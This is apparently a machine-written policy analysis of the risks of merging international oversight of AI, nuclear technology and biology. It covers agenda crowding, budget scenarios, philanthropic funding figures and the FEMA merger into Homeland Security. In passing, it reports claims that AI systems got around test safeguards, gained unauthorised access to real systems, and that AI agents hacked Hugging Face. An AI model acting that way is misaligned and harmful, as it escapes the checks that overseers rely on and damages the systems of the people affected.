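# Institutional hazards of consolidating AI, nuclear and biological oversight

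## The bodies that would be merged and the proposals to merge them

Governments oversee nuclear technology, dangerous biology and artificial intelligence (AI) through separate international bodies, which differ widely in age, funding and power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The World Health Organization (WHO) watches for epidemics, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) bans biological weapons but assigns no one to check compliance. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI. Consolidation means moving some or all oversight of these three hazards into one institution.

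Such a merger could go wrong in four ways. Work on one hazard could take money, staff and leaders' attention that the other two need. A single breakdown could stop the oversight of all three. A body that acts only by consensus could be too slow to keep up with AI. The existing organisations and their member states could also resist the merger. How serious each problem is depends a good deal on how far the merger goes.

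### Three degrees of consolidation

A full merger creates one institution with one governing board, one budget and one head for all three hazards. The UN did something similar on a smaller scale and within a single subject in 2010, when the General Assembly dissolved four offices that worked on equality for women and moved their tasks to a new entity, UN Women, under one executive director. If governments did the same with hazards, one board would decide how many inspectors to send to uranium plants, which laboratory rules to recommend and which AI models to test, and spending more on one of these tasks would leave less for the others.

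An umbrella body is a single institution with a looser structure. Its hazard divisions might share a director, a building and a legal office, but they keep separate budgets and decision rules. The World Bank Group works roughly this way. Its five organisations share a president, but the International Finance Corporation, which lends to private firms, has its own founding treaty and capital.

The lightest degree of merger is a joint secretariat, in which one permanent staff serves several treaties that each keep their own member states and decision-making. For example, one secretariat in Geneva serves the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, which deal with hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals and long-lasting pollutants. A government can join one of these treaties without joining the others.

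Cooperation alone is not consolidation. Two agencies that exchange data or run a joint exercise remain two agencies, and either can walk away.

### What exists now

The table lists the bodies that a merger would have to absorb or connect. Staff and budget figures are approximations for the mid-2020s.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Staff | Annual budget | Powers | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
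| IAEA | 1957 | Its Statute, a treaty | About 2,500 | Regular budget of a little over €400 million | Inspects nuclear material under agreements with states; issues safety standards; helps states use nuclear technology | Simple majority on most questions, two-thirds on the budget; consensus by habit |
| WHO | 1948 | Its Constitution, a treaty | About 9,000 before the cuts of 2025, fewer since | About $2.1 billion (half of the two-year budget for 2026–27) | Declares international health emergencies; adopts health regulations; cannot enter a laboratory uninvited | Simple majority, two-thirds on important questions; regulations bind members that do not opt out |
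| BWC, with its Implementation Support Unit (ISU) | 1972, in force from 1975; ISU 2006 | A treaty; the ISU rests on a decision of the treaty's members | Four posts | Roughly $2 million, meetings included | The ISU organises meetings and collects national reports; no inspectorate | Consensus |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | General Assembly resolution | 40 experts, with support from the UN Secretariat | No large standing budget; UN resources and voluntary gifts | Assesses evidence and publishes reports | Makes no rules for states |
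| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | The same resolution | None of its own | As for the Panel | Brings governments and others together to exchange views | Takes no binding decisions |

The BWC's states parties, the states that have joined the treaty and must obey it, decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them formally objects. WHO regulations take effect by tacit acceptance, which means that a rule change binds every member that does not object by a deadline. The ISU is part of the UN's disarmament office, and with a staff of four it can do little to defend its mandate, the tasks and powers that member states have given it.

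Assessed and voluntary contributions fund these bodies. Assessed contributions are dues based mainly on the size of each member's economy, and the organisation can plan around the total. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations and others, who often specify how the money must be used. The IAEA's regular budget consists largely of dues, while voluntary money pays for much of its technical aid to poorer countries. The WHO has for years relied on voluntary contributions for most of its spending. The BWC's members share its small costs, and late payments have more than once put its meetings at risk. A merged institution would inherit these arrangements, along with donors who gave money to address one hazard and do not want to fund work on others.

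No UN body inspects AI developers or has the power to demand access to a model, enter a data centre or order a test. The Panel's 40 experts study what AI does and report on it. According to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), their three-year term began on 12 February 2026. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. A merger would therefore combine one agency with inspectors, one with a large health staff and emergency powers, a treaty with almost no staff, and AI oversight, for which no inspection body has yet been created.

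Governments disagree even about these modest AI bodies. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed the text, which concerns support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December.

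### One body for several dangers: Baruch and Wilson

The idea that one international effort should deal with several kinds of weapons is as old as the UN. In January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). One passage addressed the wider mandate. Baruch argued that before a country gives up a winning weapon, it needs a guarantee against those who would illegally use other weapons, including "bacteriological, biological, gas". He said that if the world found a way to control atomic weapons, it could reasonably hope to prevent the use of the others too.

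The International Atomic Development Authority that Baruch went on to describe would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onward, and would license and inspect the harmless ones. It would also hold a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Its functions did not include controlling biological or chemical weapons. Baruch proposed controlling atomic weapons first and other weapons afterwards, so calling him the founder of the merged agency would overstate his position.

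Two details of the plan bear on later arguments about merging. Baruch insisted that the Authority must lead the world in atomic knowledge, because inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected would miss the signs of misuse. He also wanted this single authority to spread its dangerous plants and stockpiles of raw material around the world. He was thinking of national security, but the distinction between one authority and one location is useful to anyone worried about a single failure.

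The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and governments then dealt with the dangers one by one. They founded the IAEA in 1957 and agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1968. Around the same time, they began negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons because a biological ban looked easier to obtain. They signed the BWC in 1972 but did not sign the chemical treaty until 1993.

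Grant Wilson's *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (2013) came much closer to proposing consolidation. Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted one treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of a billionth of a metre) and AI, but not nuclear technology. He gave three reasons. First, these technologies were likely to merge. His examples include a nanoparticle that releases a lethal engineered organism when it detects certain genes, and an AI system that invents new tools in both of the other fields. Second, a single treaty would give the public one central place to decide what risks to accept. Third, a flexible treaty could cover dangers not yet discovered, so states would not have to negotiate from scratch each time.

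Under Wilson's proposed treaty, a body of experts would decide when the evidence gave reasonable grounds for concern about a technology. That finding would oblige states to restrict or even ban the technology, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. The treaty would also include binding rules for scientists, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publication. Wilson considered placing it under the UN, which had money and political weight, or under the WHO, which had experience with laboratories but had so far produced only one convention, on tobacco. He also considered amending existing treaties, including the BWC, which would have been easier, but rejected this because states had written them for other purposes and would have to change them radically.

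His argument for a worldwide treaty is stronger than his argument for a single treaty covering several technologies. If one country bans a dangerous line of research, the work can move to another, which is a good reason to include every state but has little bearing on whether biology and AI belong under the same experts. Only his point about merging technologies addresses that question, and in 2013 its examples were mostly forecasts. The list of subjects also proved hard to limit. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, a short companion piece (Wilson and Baum, 2013), added geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

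### The call of September 2026

Wilson had counted AI among future dangers, but on 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, described it as a present one in a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They note that AI systems have recently got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

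Twenty-two people had signed at the launch: leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one more country had joined by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). These absences matter more than the signatures because an institution for verifying frontier AI would have to work mainly in the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

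The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no testing regime. Støre, one of its sponsors, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he also preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, in remarks relayed by DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN would house it. Støre mentioned the G7 and the G20 as more focused places to start.

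The signatories proposed a new agency like the IAEA rather than AI oversight inside the IAEA, and they did not ask for it to have a nuclear or biological role. The other proposals of 2026 are also limited to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told G7 leaders in June that the world needed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing AI (AP, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, 2026). China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 signatory countries by Mills's account. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

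A full merger of AI, nuclear and biological oversight is therefore a design option that governments are not negotiating. Partial consolidation is a nearer prospect. The September signatories asked states to build on existing mechanisms, and a government that wanted to save time or money could read that as an invitation to give AI tasks to an agency that already has inspectors, buildings and a budget.

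### What is known about centralising AI governance

There is little research on the question. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* counts only a handful of studies of whether international law or the UN is fit to deal with global catastrophes. The most useful comparison comes from *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which draws on the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to examine how far the world should house AI issues under one institution. It does not discuss joining AI to nuclear or biological oversight.

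They found two considerations in favour of centralising. One is political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The other is efficiency, which also affects who can take part, because poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to follow many bodies meeting in many cities.

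They weigh these against the slowness of founding large institutions and a brittleness that can persist afterwards. A central body gives lobbyists a single institution to capture. Its failure affects many issues at once, and even a body that merely disappoints can block better efforts for years. They also describe a trade-off between breadth of membership and depth of obligation, because strict rules keep powerful states out. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

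Other considerations can favor either merging bodies or keeping them separate. Where several bodies exist, states can choose the forum that suits them. Rich countries, for example, moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners also left a stalled forum to obtain the treaty that banned landmines. Separate bodies can also learn to coordinate without a central authority, though in trade that took decades.

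Cihon and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on design, and that states should watch whether the scattered AI bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps before deciding to centralise. Their greatest fear was a badly designed central body that nobody could later undo. But they thought a well-designed central regime could be beneficial if it covered "a set of coherent issues". Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks plausibly make such a set. An advocate of merging has to show that AI models, enriched uranium and smallpox do too.

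### The case for merging

The argument for a merger assumes that overseeing AI, nuclear technology and biology takes many of the same skills, that money for this oversight is scarce, and that some dangers cross the boundaries between the existing bodies' responsibilities. If all three assumptions are true, one institution could do the work for less money than several and could catch threats that the separate bodies now miss.

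The premise about skills is partly right. An inspector in any of these fields has to negotiate access to a site, protect commercial secrets, notice a doctored record and write a report that hostile governments will believe. The IAEA has decades of practice at this. Specialists in machine learning are also expensive and hard to hire, and Cihon and colleagues note that separate bodies must each recruit their own. But the things being inspected differ greatly. Nuclear inspectors track a material that they can weigh, seal in a container and find again a year later. A pathogen can be regrown from a trace, and a trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in secret. The three fields therefore have much more in common in how to run an inspection than in what to measure. Baruch's demand that the overseer lead its field in knowledge would be harder to meet in three fields than in one.

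Merging the BWC's four-person staff into a larger agency would save almost nothing, because the convention's whole annual cost is around a thousandth of the WHO's budget. Real savings would have to come from the administration of the large agencies, or from governments that could send one delegation where they now send several. The argument for merging is stronger on capacity than on savings. A tiny unit that could use a large agency's lawyers, data systems and scientists could do work that it cannot do now, even if the total cost stayed the same.

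The premise that some dangers cross categories is probably the strongest, and it has gained force since Wilson wrote. DCNews's report on the September call lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous killer robots as three major dangers. If an AI model helped someone design a pathogen, the AI bodies would be concerned with the model and the biological bodies with the weapon, and each might wait for the other to act. Researchers have long grouped these risks. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) classes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes from new technology together because any of them could permanently limit humanity's future. That shared scale of harm is a reason to care about all of them, but it does not by itself justify merging the bodies that oversee them.

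Environmental law offers a real example of separate bodies working against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty promoted what climate negotiators were trying to reduce. Cihon and colleagues cite the episode as a drawback of having no central authority. The contradiction lasted almost three decades, but states resolved it by amending the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone and climate treaties are still separate.

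## How one hazard takes money and attention from the others

Agenda crowding occurs when one hazard draws money, staff or leaders' attention away from another in the same institution. If one institution oversaw AI, nuclear technology and biology, AI would be most likely to gain these resources and biology, which has a weaker legal footing than nuclear technology, would be most likely to lose them.

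Two other changes can look the same in a budget table. A board might move money from biology to AI because it has good evidence that AI has become the larger danger. That move may make the world safer. Or new money might double AI's budget while biology's stays the same. Biology's share would then shrink, but the board wouldn't have to cancel any laboratory visits.

Comparing a hazard's budget in the merged body with what it would have received in its own institution distinguishes these cases. Suppose a merged body cuts its biological division from $25 million to $18 million. If governments had lost interest in biology and would have cut a separate agency to $18 million too, the merger did not cause the loss. If a separate agency would have kept its $25 million, the merger cost biology $7 million. When AI's budget grows from new money, the biological division is not cut, and biology gets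 $25 million with or without the merger.

A justified shift is harder to classify. If governments agree that the danger has moved, they would probably cut a separate biological agency too, so the merger is again not to blame. But a single board can also make a sensible transfer that two separate boards would never agree on, which is one reason to merge. Biological oversight then loses resources that a separate agency would have kept, so the merger did cause the loss. Whether the loss was a mistake depends on the size of the two risks.

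After a merger, the budget a separate agency would have had can only be estimated from what the hazard received before the merger and from the budgets of similar bodies that stayed separate. The 2003 transfer of FEMA, the US disaster agency, into the Department of Homeland Security allows such a comparison.

### Leaders can attend to only a few problems at once

Specialists handle most public problems most of the time, and an institution can work on many of them at once. A problem reaches the institution's leaders only when it requires a large decision. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) studied how the American government sorts the information that lobbyists, agencies and researchers press on it. They argue that a problem with the leaders' attention takes up space on the agenda, which can produce priorities that nobody chose. A warning that would lead to action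 in a quiet month may lead to none in a crowded one, even if it is just as serious. The neglected problem stays with the specialists, errors build up, and leaders later correct them in one abrupt change.

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The director of a merged agency would have spent that month dealing with the attack, calls from ministers and an emergency board meeting. If a report of a suspicious outbreak had arrived in the same week, the biological division could have continued its routine work, but it would have had to wait for anything that needed the director, such as asking a government to admit a team. The wait would have been shorter if the head of the division could decide more alone. Division heads would have more of this authority in an umbrella body than in a full merger, which is a reason to expect one hazard to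 take less attention from the others there.

There is some statistical evidence that issues compete in this way, though it concerns the public and not governing boards. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, followed three issues in the United States over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. He compared the number of stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three television networks with the percentage of people who named each issue as the country's most important problem. His model can be written as:

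change in P = b × (M × Q) − c × (N × P)

P is the share of the public worried about an issue, and M is the amount of news about it. Q and N are the same measures for a competing issue. All four values on the right are from the previous week, and the products are summed over the competing issues. The first product represents people who shift their worry to this issue from a competing one because of the news, and the second represents people who shift the other way.

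The deficit and the war each drew worried people away from the other about equally. Zhu counted four of the six relationships between the issues as competitive, but two of the four, in which recession news drew people away from the deficit and the war, were not statistically significant. In the other two, news about the war or the deficit made people more worried about the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about damage to the economy. The three issues made up only about 40 per cent of the main concerns the public named. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, later found that attention to one subject displaced attention to another in four months of news, blogs and Twitter posts after South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster in 2014.

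The recession result matters for AI and biology because people often discuss the two together. Coverage of the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI listed biological weapons among the dangers. An AI scare could therefore bring more attention to biological risks, at least those that involve AI. Natural Ebola outbreaks, old stocks of smallpox virus and most nuclear inspections have no such link to AI.

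### Staff favour work that produces numbers

Crowding can also occur among staff far below the director. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks, whose burden depends only on the total attention given to them. If the employer pays more for results in one task, the employee moves attention to it from the rest. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder on the basic skills in the test and do less to encourage untested qualities such as curiosity or good writing. The model implies that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for every task that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well.

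Government agencies rarely pay bonuses of this kind, but they must show results to their funders. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the theory to American federal agencies and concluded that they systematically underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. His main case is the US Forest Service, which must both supply timber and protect wildlife, and which some observers accuse of putting timber first. Better measurement would help, but agencies often fail to develop it because of their history and their staff's professional training.

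Biology would be at a disadvantage in a merged institution because the results of biological oversight are hard to measure. Nuclear inspectors can report how many sites they visited and how many kilograms of material they accounted for, and evaluators of AI models can report test scores. Biological oversight mainly serves to prevent attacks and laboratory accidents, and nobody can count the ones that did not happen. A director defending the budget before a hundred governments will find the nuclear and AI figures easier to present.

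However, Biber's condition about conflict is only partly met. Nuclear inspectors cannot check virus laboratories, so nuclear and biological oversight do not compete for their time. The three hazards would compete for the time of staff who serve all of them, such as lawyers, data analysts and those who write reports for the board. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the others in another, and separate hazard divisions would do roughly that. Biber also considers splitting goals between agencies, but notes that this is often impractical because the goals are tied together.

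A single agency may be the better choice even when its goals conflict. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to confirm that an agency with several missions performs worse when its staff are unsure which has priority, but it also shows that one agency can still do better than two if the underlying tasks need coordination. Unlike counting uranium cylinders, checking whether an AI model can help design a pathogen is such a task, because it takes people who understand the model and people who understand the pathogen.

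### What happens when the budget cannot grow

International organisations often have to take on new work without new money. The IAEA's member states, for example, held its regular budget to zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, so it rose only with prices. Under such a rule, every new task has to take money from an existing one.

In a hypothetical case, a merged body has a fixed budget of 100 units, with 60 for nuclear work, 25 for biology and 15 for AI. Governments then decide that AI needs 40 units, so the board has to take 25 from the other two divisions. Where the cuts fall depends largely on which tasks the law protects.

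| Case | Nuclear | Biology | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Proportional cut | 42.4 | 17.6 | 40 | 100 |
| Law protects 50 nuclear units | 52.9 | 7.1 | 40 | 100 |
| Law protects all 60 nuclear units | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 25 units of new money for AI | 60 | 25 | 40 | 125 |

A proportional cut takes about 29 per cent from each division. But the IAEA has signed inspection agreements with states and cannot simply stop carrying them out, while the biological weapons treaty requires no inspections. If the law protects L units of nuclear work, the cut of 25 falls proportionally on the remaining 85 − L units, and biology keeps 25 × (1 − 25/(85 − L)). As L rises from 0 to 60, biology's budget falls from 17.6 units to nothing, and it loses the last 7.1 of those units as L goes from 50 to 60.

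In practice, a merged body would probably not cut biological work to zero. WHO members have legal duties to report and respond to outbreaks, and the organisation could not drop the staff who handle those reports. Because the treaty bodies' legal protection is uneven, cuts would still tend to fall on optional biological work, such as advice on laboratory safety or help for countries that want to check their own compliance.

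If governments instead give AI 25 units of new money, nuclear work and biology keep their full budgets. Attention is harder to expand. Suppose the board meets for 40 hours a year and divides its time in line with the budget. Biology's share of the budget falls from a quarter to a fifth (25 units out of 125), so its board time falls from 10 hours to 8. The board could make up the difference by meeting for 50 hours, but the director's working week would stay the same length, and an AI crisis could take up a far larger share of it than AI's share of the budget.

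### Does AI funding crowd out biosecurity?

The argument that AI would crowd out biosecurity (work to prevent engineered or accidental outbreaks) depends on four claims: that the money available is more or less fixed, that AI would win most contests over it, that AI's gains would come at the expense of biological work, and that biology would have done better alone. The spending figures for 2025 and 2026 support some of these claims much better than others.

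The amount of philanthropic money is not fixed. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grants platform Manifund, lists the main private funders of AI safety. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because it passes between funders. The largest entry for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, is for catastrophic risks and may include hazards other than AI. Even allowing generously for these problems, the total has grown fast. It may grow further, as *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes a surge of new giving from the technology industry.

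Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of these funders and supports both fields. Alexander Berger wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that nearly all its funds had higher budgets in 2026, though it still faced some zero-sum choices between them. Treaty organisations, by contrast, depend largely on dues and government grants, and the WHO had to cut staff in 2025 while AI spending boomed elsewhere.

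AI seems to get more money than biosecurity when both fields depend on one funder. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its wider spending on AI safety, security and training people for the field rose from $168 million (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*) to $351 million. Its main AI fund gave $324 million in 2025 alone. Its biosecurity fund had given a little over $260 million in its whole history, according to Coefficient's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* as it stood in March 2026. Staff are also concentrated in AI, with 43 of the 119 people who work on grants in teams devoted to it.

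These figures cannot show that biosecurity grants are lower than they would have been without the AI boom, and there are signs that they are higher. One person has led Coefficient Giving's grants for both AI safety and biosecurity since early 2025, an arrangement similar to a small umbrella body, and the organisation says it is expanding both. When Coefficient asked for new biosecurity proposals in 2026, one reason it gave was that AI could make it easier for people to develop biological weapons.

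Some money meant for AI safety also pays for biological work. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes "bio-resilience" in its AI programme and appointed a head for it in July 2026. The Foundation said in June that it was completing more than $130 million in grants under that programme, but by November it had not named the recipients. BlueDot Impact began as a school for AI safety, but all ten projects for which it was seeking founders in November 2026 concerned biosecurity, according to Manifund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. These examples count against the claim that AI safety has gained money at the expense of biological work.

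AI funders choose the biological work that bears on AI, so their money helps biosecurity as a whole less than it might seem to. Testing a model's answers about viruses does not check who handles viruses in a laboratory. AI budgets are also unlikely to fund meetings of the biological weapons treaty. A country could therefore spend more on biosecurity each year while spending less on inspections, disease surveillance and treaty work.

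Government spending gives the crowding argument little support. Public programmes on AI safety are hard to add up because budgets seldom list them separately, but two mentioned by Manifund give an idea of scale. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. In the United States, the AI Forge research programme offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary said the vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, and he did not want the money for AI. The WHO's cuts that year followed an American decision to leave the organisation. The Pandemic Fund complained in *Looking Back on 2025, Moving Forward Together* (January 2026)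 of stretched global attention and strained resources for pandemic preparedness, but did not blame AI.

These cuts also weaken the claim that biology would have done better alone. Governments have kept the biological weapons treaty separate for half a century, but they did not agree to give it a permanent staff until 2006, and that staff still has only four posts. A merged body could hardly give it less money. The WHO's outbreak work has more to lose, since it has thousands of staff and a large budget behind it, but being separate did not stop donors from leaving. Biology could well lose money in a full merger that depended on fixed dues, but the recent figures do not show that it is losing money to AI now.

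Unlike money, attention is scarce even for the richest funders. Berger described the time of staff who assess grants as scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from one of Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually go unspent. If the staff who assess AI grants are this short of time when money is plentiful, a director responsible for three hazards would be too.

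### How far ring-fenced budgets help

An advocate of merging can reply that governments need only ring-fence the money, reserving a fixed sum for each hazard. In the invented example, the 25 units for biology could not then be moved, and governments that wanted more for AI would have to pay for it or take it from nuclear work. This is a good answer to the problem of one hazard taking another's budget, and an umbrella body would have such divisions by design. The answer is much stronger if the founding treaty contains the rule, because a board that can set a ring-fence by an ordinary vote can remove it the same way in the first difficult year.

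The protection can still weaken while the rule remains in force. If biology's budget stays at 25 units and prices rise by 3 per cent a year, after ten years it will buy only what 18.6 units bought at the start, a loss almost as large as the proportional cut would have caused. Donors can also undo part of the benefit. A government that used to give biology 5 units in voluntary money may give them to AI instead once it sees that dues guarantee the biology division's budget, and no rule inside the institution can stop it.

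Someone also has to decide what counts as biology. A test of whether an AI model can help design a virus could reasonably go on either budget, and a director short of AI money would have a strong incentive to charge it to biology. Funders already face such choices. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, filed under risks from advanced AI. This was not improper, but with a ring-fence in place, the label would determine which hazard's budget covered the grant. An outside auditor with a written definition would help, though the definition would need regular revision as the fields change.

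Ring-fencing a division's budget does not guarantee it the leaders' time. A biological division with a full budget may still need the director to sign an agreement, press a reluctant government or appoint a senior scientist. Fixed places on the agenda are a partial remedy. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) points out that policymakers schedule some issues to return at intervals so that they eventually get attention. A merged board could take biology first at every second meeting, and the head of the biological division could have the power to act in an emergency without waiting for the director. These powers carry risks. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating missions inside an agency can itself lead to neglected goals or poor coordination.

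Biber would add an outside watchdog. This second agency could comment on how the first treats a neglected goal, or it could have the legal power to block decisions that fall below a minimum standard. Comments take little effort but are easy to ignore. The power to block works better but causes disputes and delay. For biology, either version would mean keeping an independent body outside the merger, and that body would need more than four people to notice when the merged institution was neglecting biology.

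## What happened when the United States merged hazard offices

The United States has put responsibility for different hazards in the same organisation at least three times since 2001. Congress moved FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. In 2018 the White House combined its global health security team with two teams that worked on weapons. By then, Homeland Security had begun to merge its nuclear detection and health offices. Critics of the FEMA and White House mergers said that work on security threats had crowded out work on natural disasters and disease, and their case is strongest for FEMA.

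### FEMA inside a much larger department

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It combined 22 agencies and nearly a quarter of a million employees, according to *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006), a study of the politics behind the merger. FEMA, until then independent, had about 2,500 positions, roughly 1 per cent of the total.

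FEMA was itself created by a merger in 1979, and its two main duties were civil defence against attack and help after natural disasters. These duties were already in tension before the department existed. According to an analysis by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, security officials in Washington tended to put civil defence first, while state and local officials worried more about floods.

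Inside the department, FEMA also had to compete with customs and immigration, which had most of the money and staff. Kamarck (2007), in *When First Responders Are Victims*, was not surprised that border problems dominated the leaders' attention. If she is right, leaders can give a small unit less time simply because larger units have more problems, even if nobody has judged the small unit's hazard less important.

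When Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast in late August 2005, FEMA had about 500 vacancies, a fifth of its positions, and eight of its ten regional directors were stand-ins. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House committee that investigated the disaster, also describes how the national emergency response teams, which travel to a disaster and direct federal work there, had declined. William Carwile, who led FEMA's operation in Mississippi, testified that the agency used to have a hand-picked team of about 125 people with its own satellite equipment and regular exercises. After 2002 the funding and the exercises stopped. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field officers warned its director, Michael Brown, that the teams were not ready. The committee found no sign that anyone had acted on the warning.

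### Where FEMA's money went

Brown blamed the merger. In a memo of March 2005, five months before the hurricane, he claimed that FEMA's core operating budget had permanently shrunk by 14.8 per cent since it joined the department, and that the agency had lost $80 million in fiscal year 2003 and $90 million in 2004. He later told Senate investigators that he had repeatedly warned White House officials about the shortage of money and staff, according to their report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006). By then he had an obvious interest in showing that the failure was not his fault.

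Andrew Maner, the department's chief financial officer, disputed that these were cuts. He said much of the money had moved with work that other offices now did for FEMA, and that some was unspent from earlier years. The House committee published the department's list of transfers, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose of the transfer ($ million) | 2003 | 2004 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness work that moved to another office | 10.6 | 28.0 | 38.6 |
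| Audits by the department's inspector general | 21.4 | 22.0 | 43.4 |
| Starting up the department | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| General cut to pay for the department's management | 0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Shared services and websites | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Shortfall at the Transportation Security Administration | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 80.1 | 89.4 | 169.5 |

About $82 million of FEMA's money moved to other offices along with work they had taken over, which supports Maner. Another $82 million went to setting up and running the new department, which supports Brown, although $30.6 million of that was left over from the 2002 Winter Olympics. Only $5.5 million went directly to filling a gap in an agency that guards against terrorism. FEMA lost a further $11.7 million in 2005 because the department expected the merger to save money.

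These accounts show the cost of merging more clearly than they show money moving from natural disasters to terrorism. The preparedness money is the uncertain case, because it went to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which had come from the Justice Department and specialised in terrorism. Its purpose may have changed even though the total did not.

### Grants for terrorism and for everything else

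The department's grants to states, fire services and police are better evidence of the shift towards terrorism. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, studied them in *Homeland Security* (GAO, 2005), completed weeks before Katrina. The two largest terrorism programmes grew from about $130 million in fiscal year 2001 to almost $2 billion in 2005. A third programme brought terrorism grants to almost $2.4 billion that year, while all-hazards programmes received about $960 million.

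Grants for all hazards had also grown since 2001, but more slowly, so for most of the period new money raised one hazard's share without cutting what the others received. That began to change when grants to firefighters fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005. The administration asked for only $500 million for 2006.

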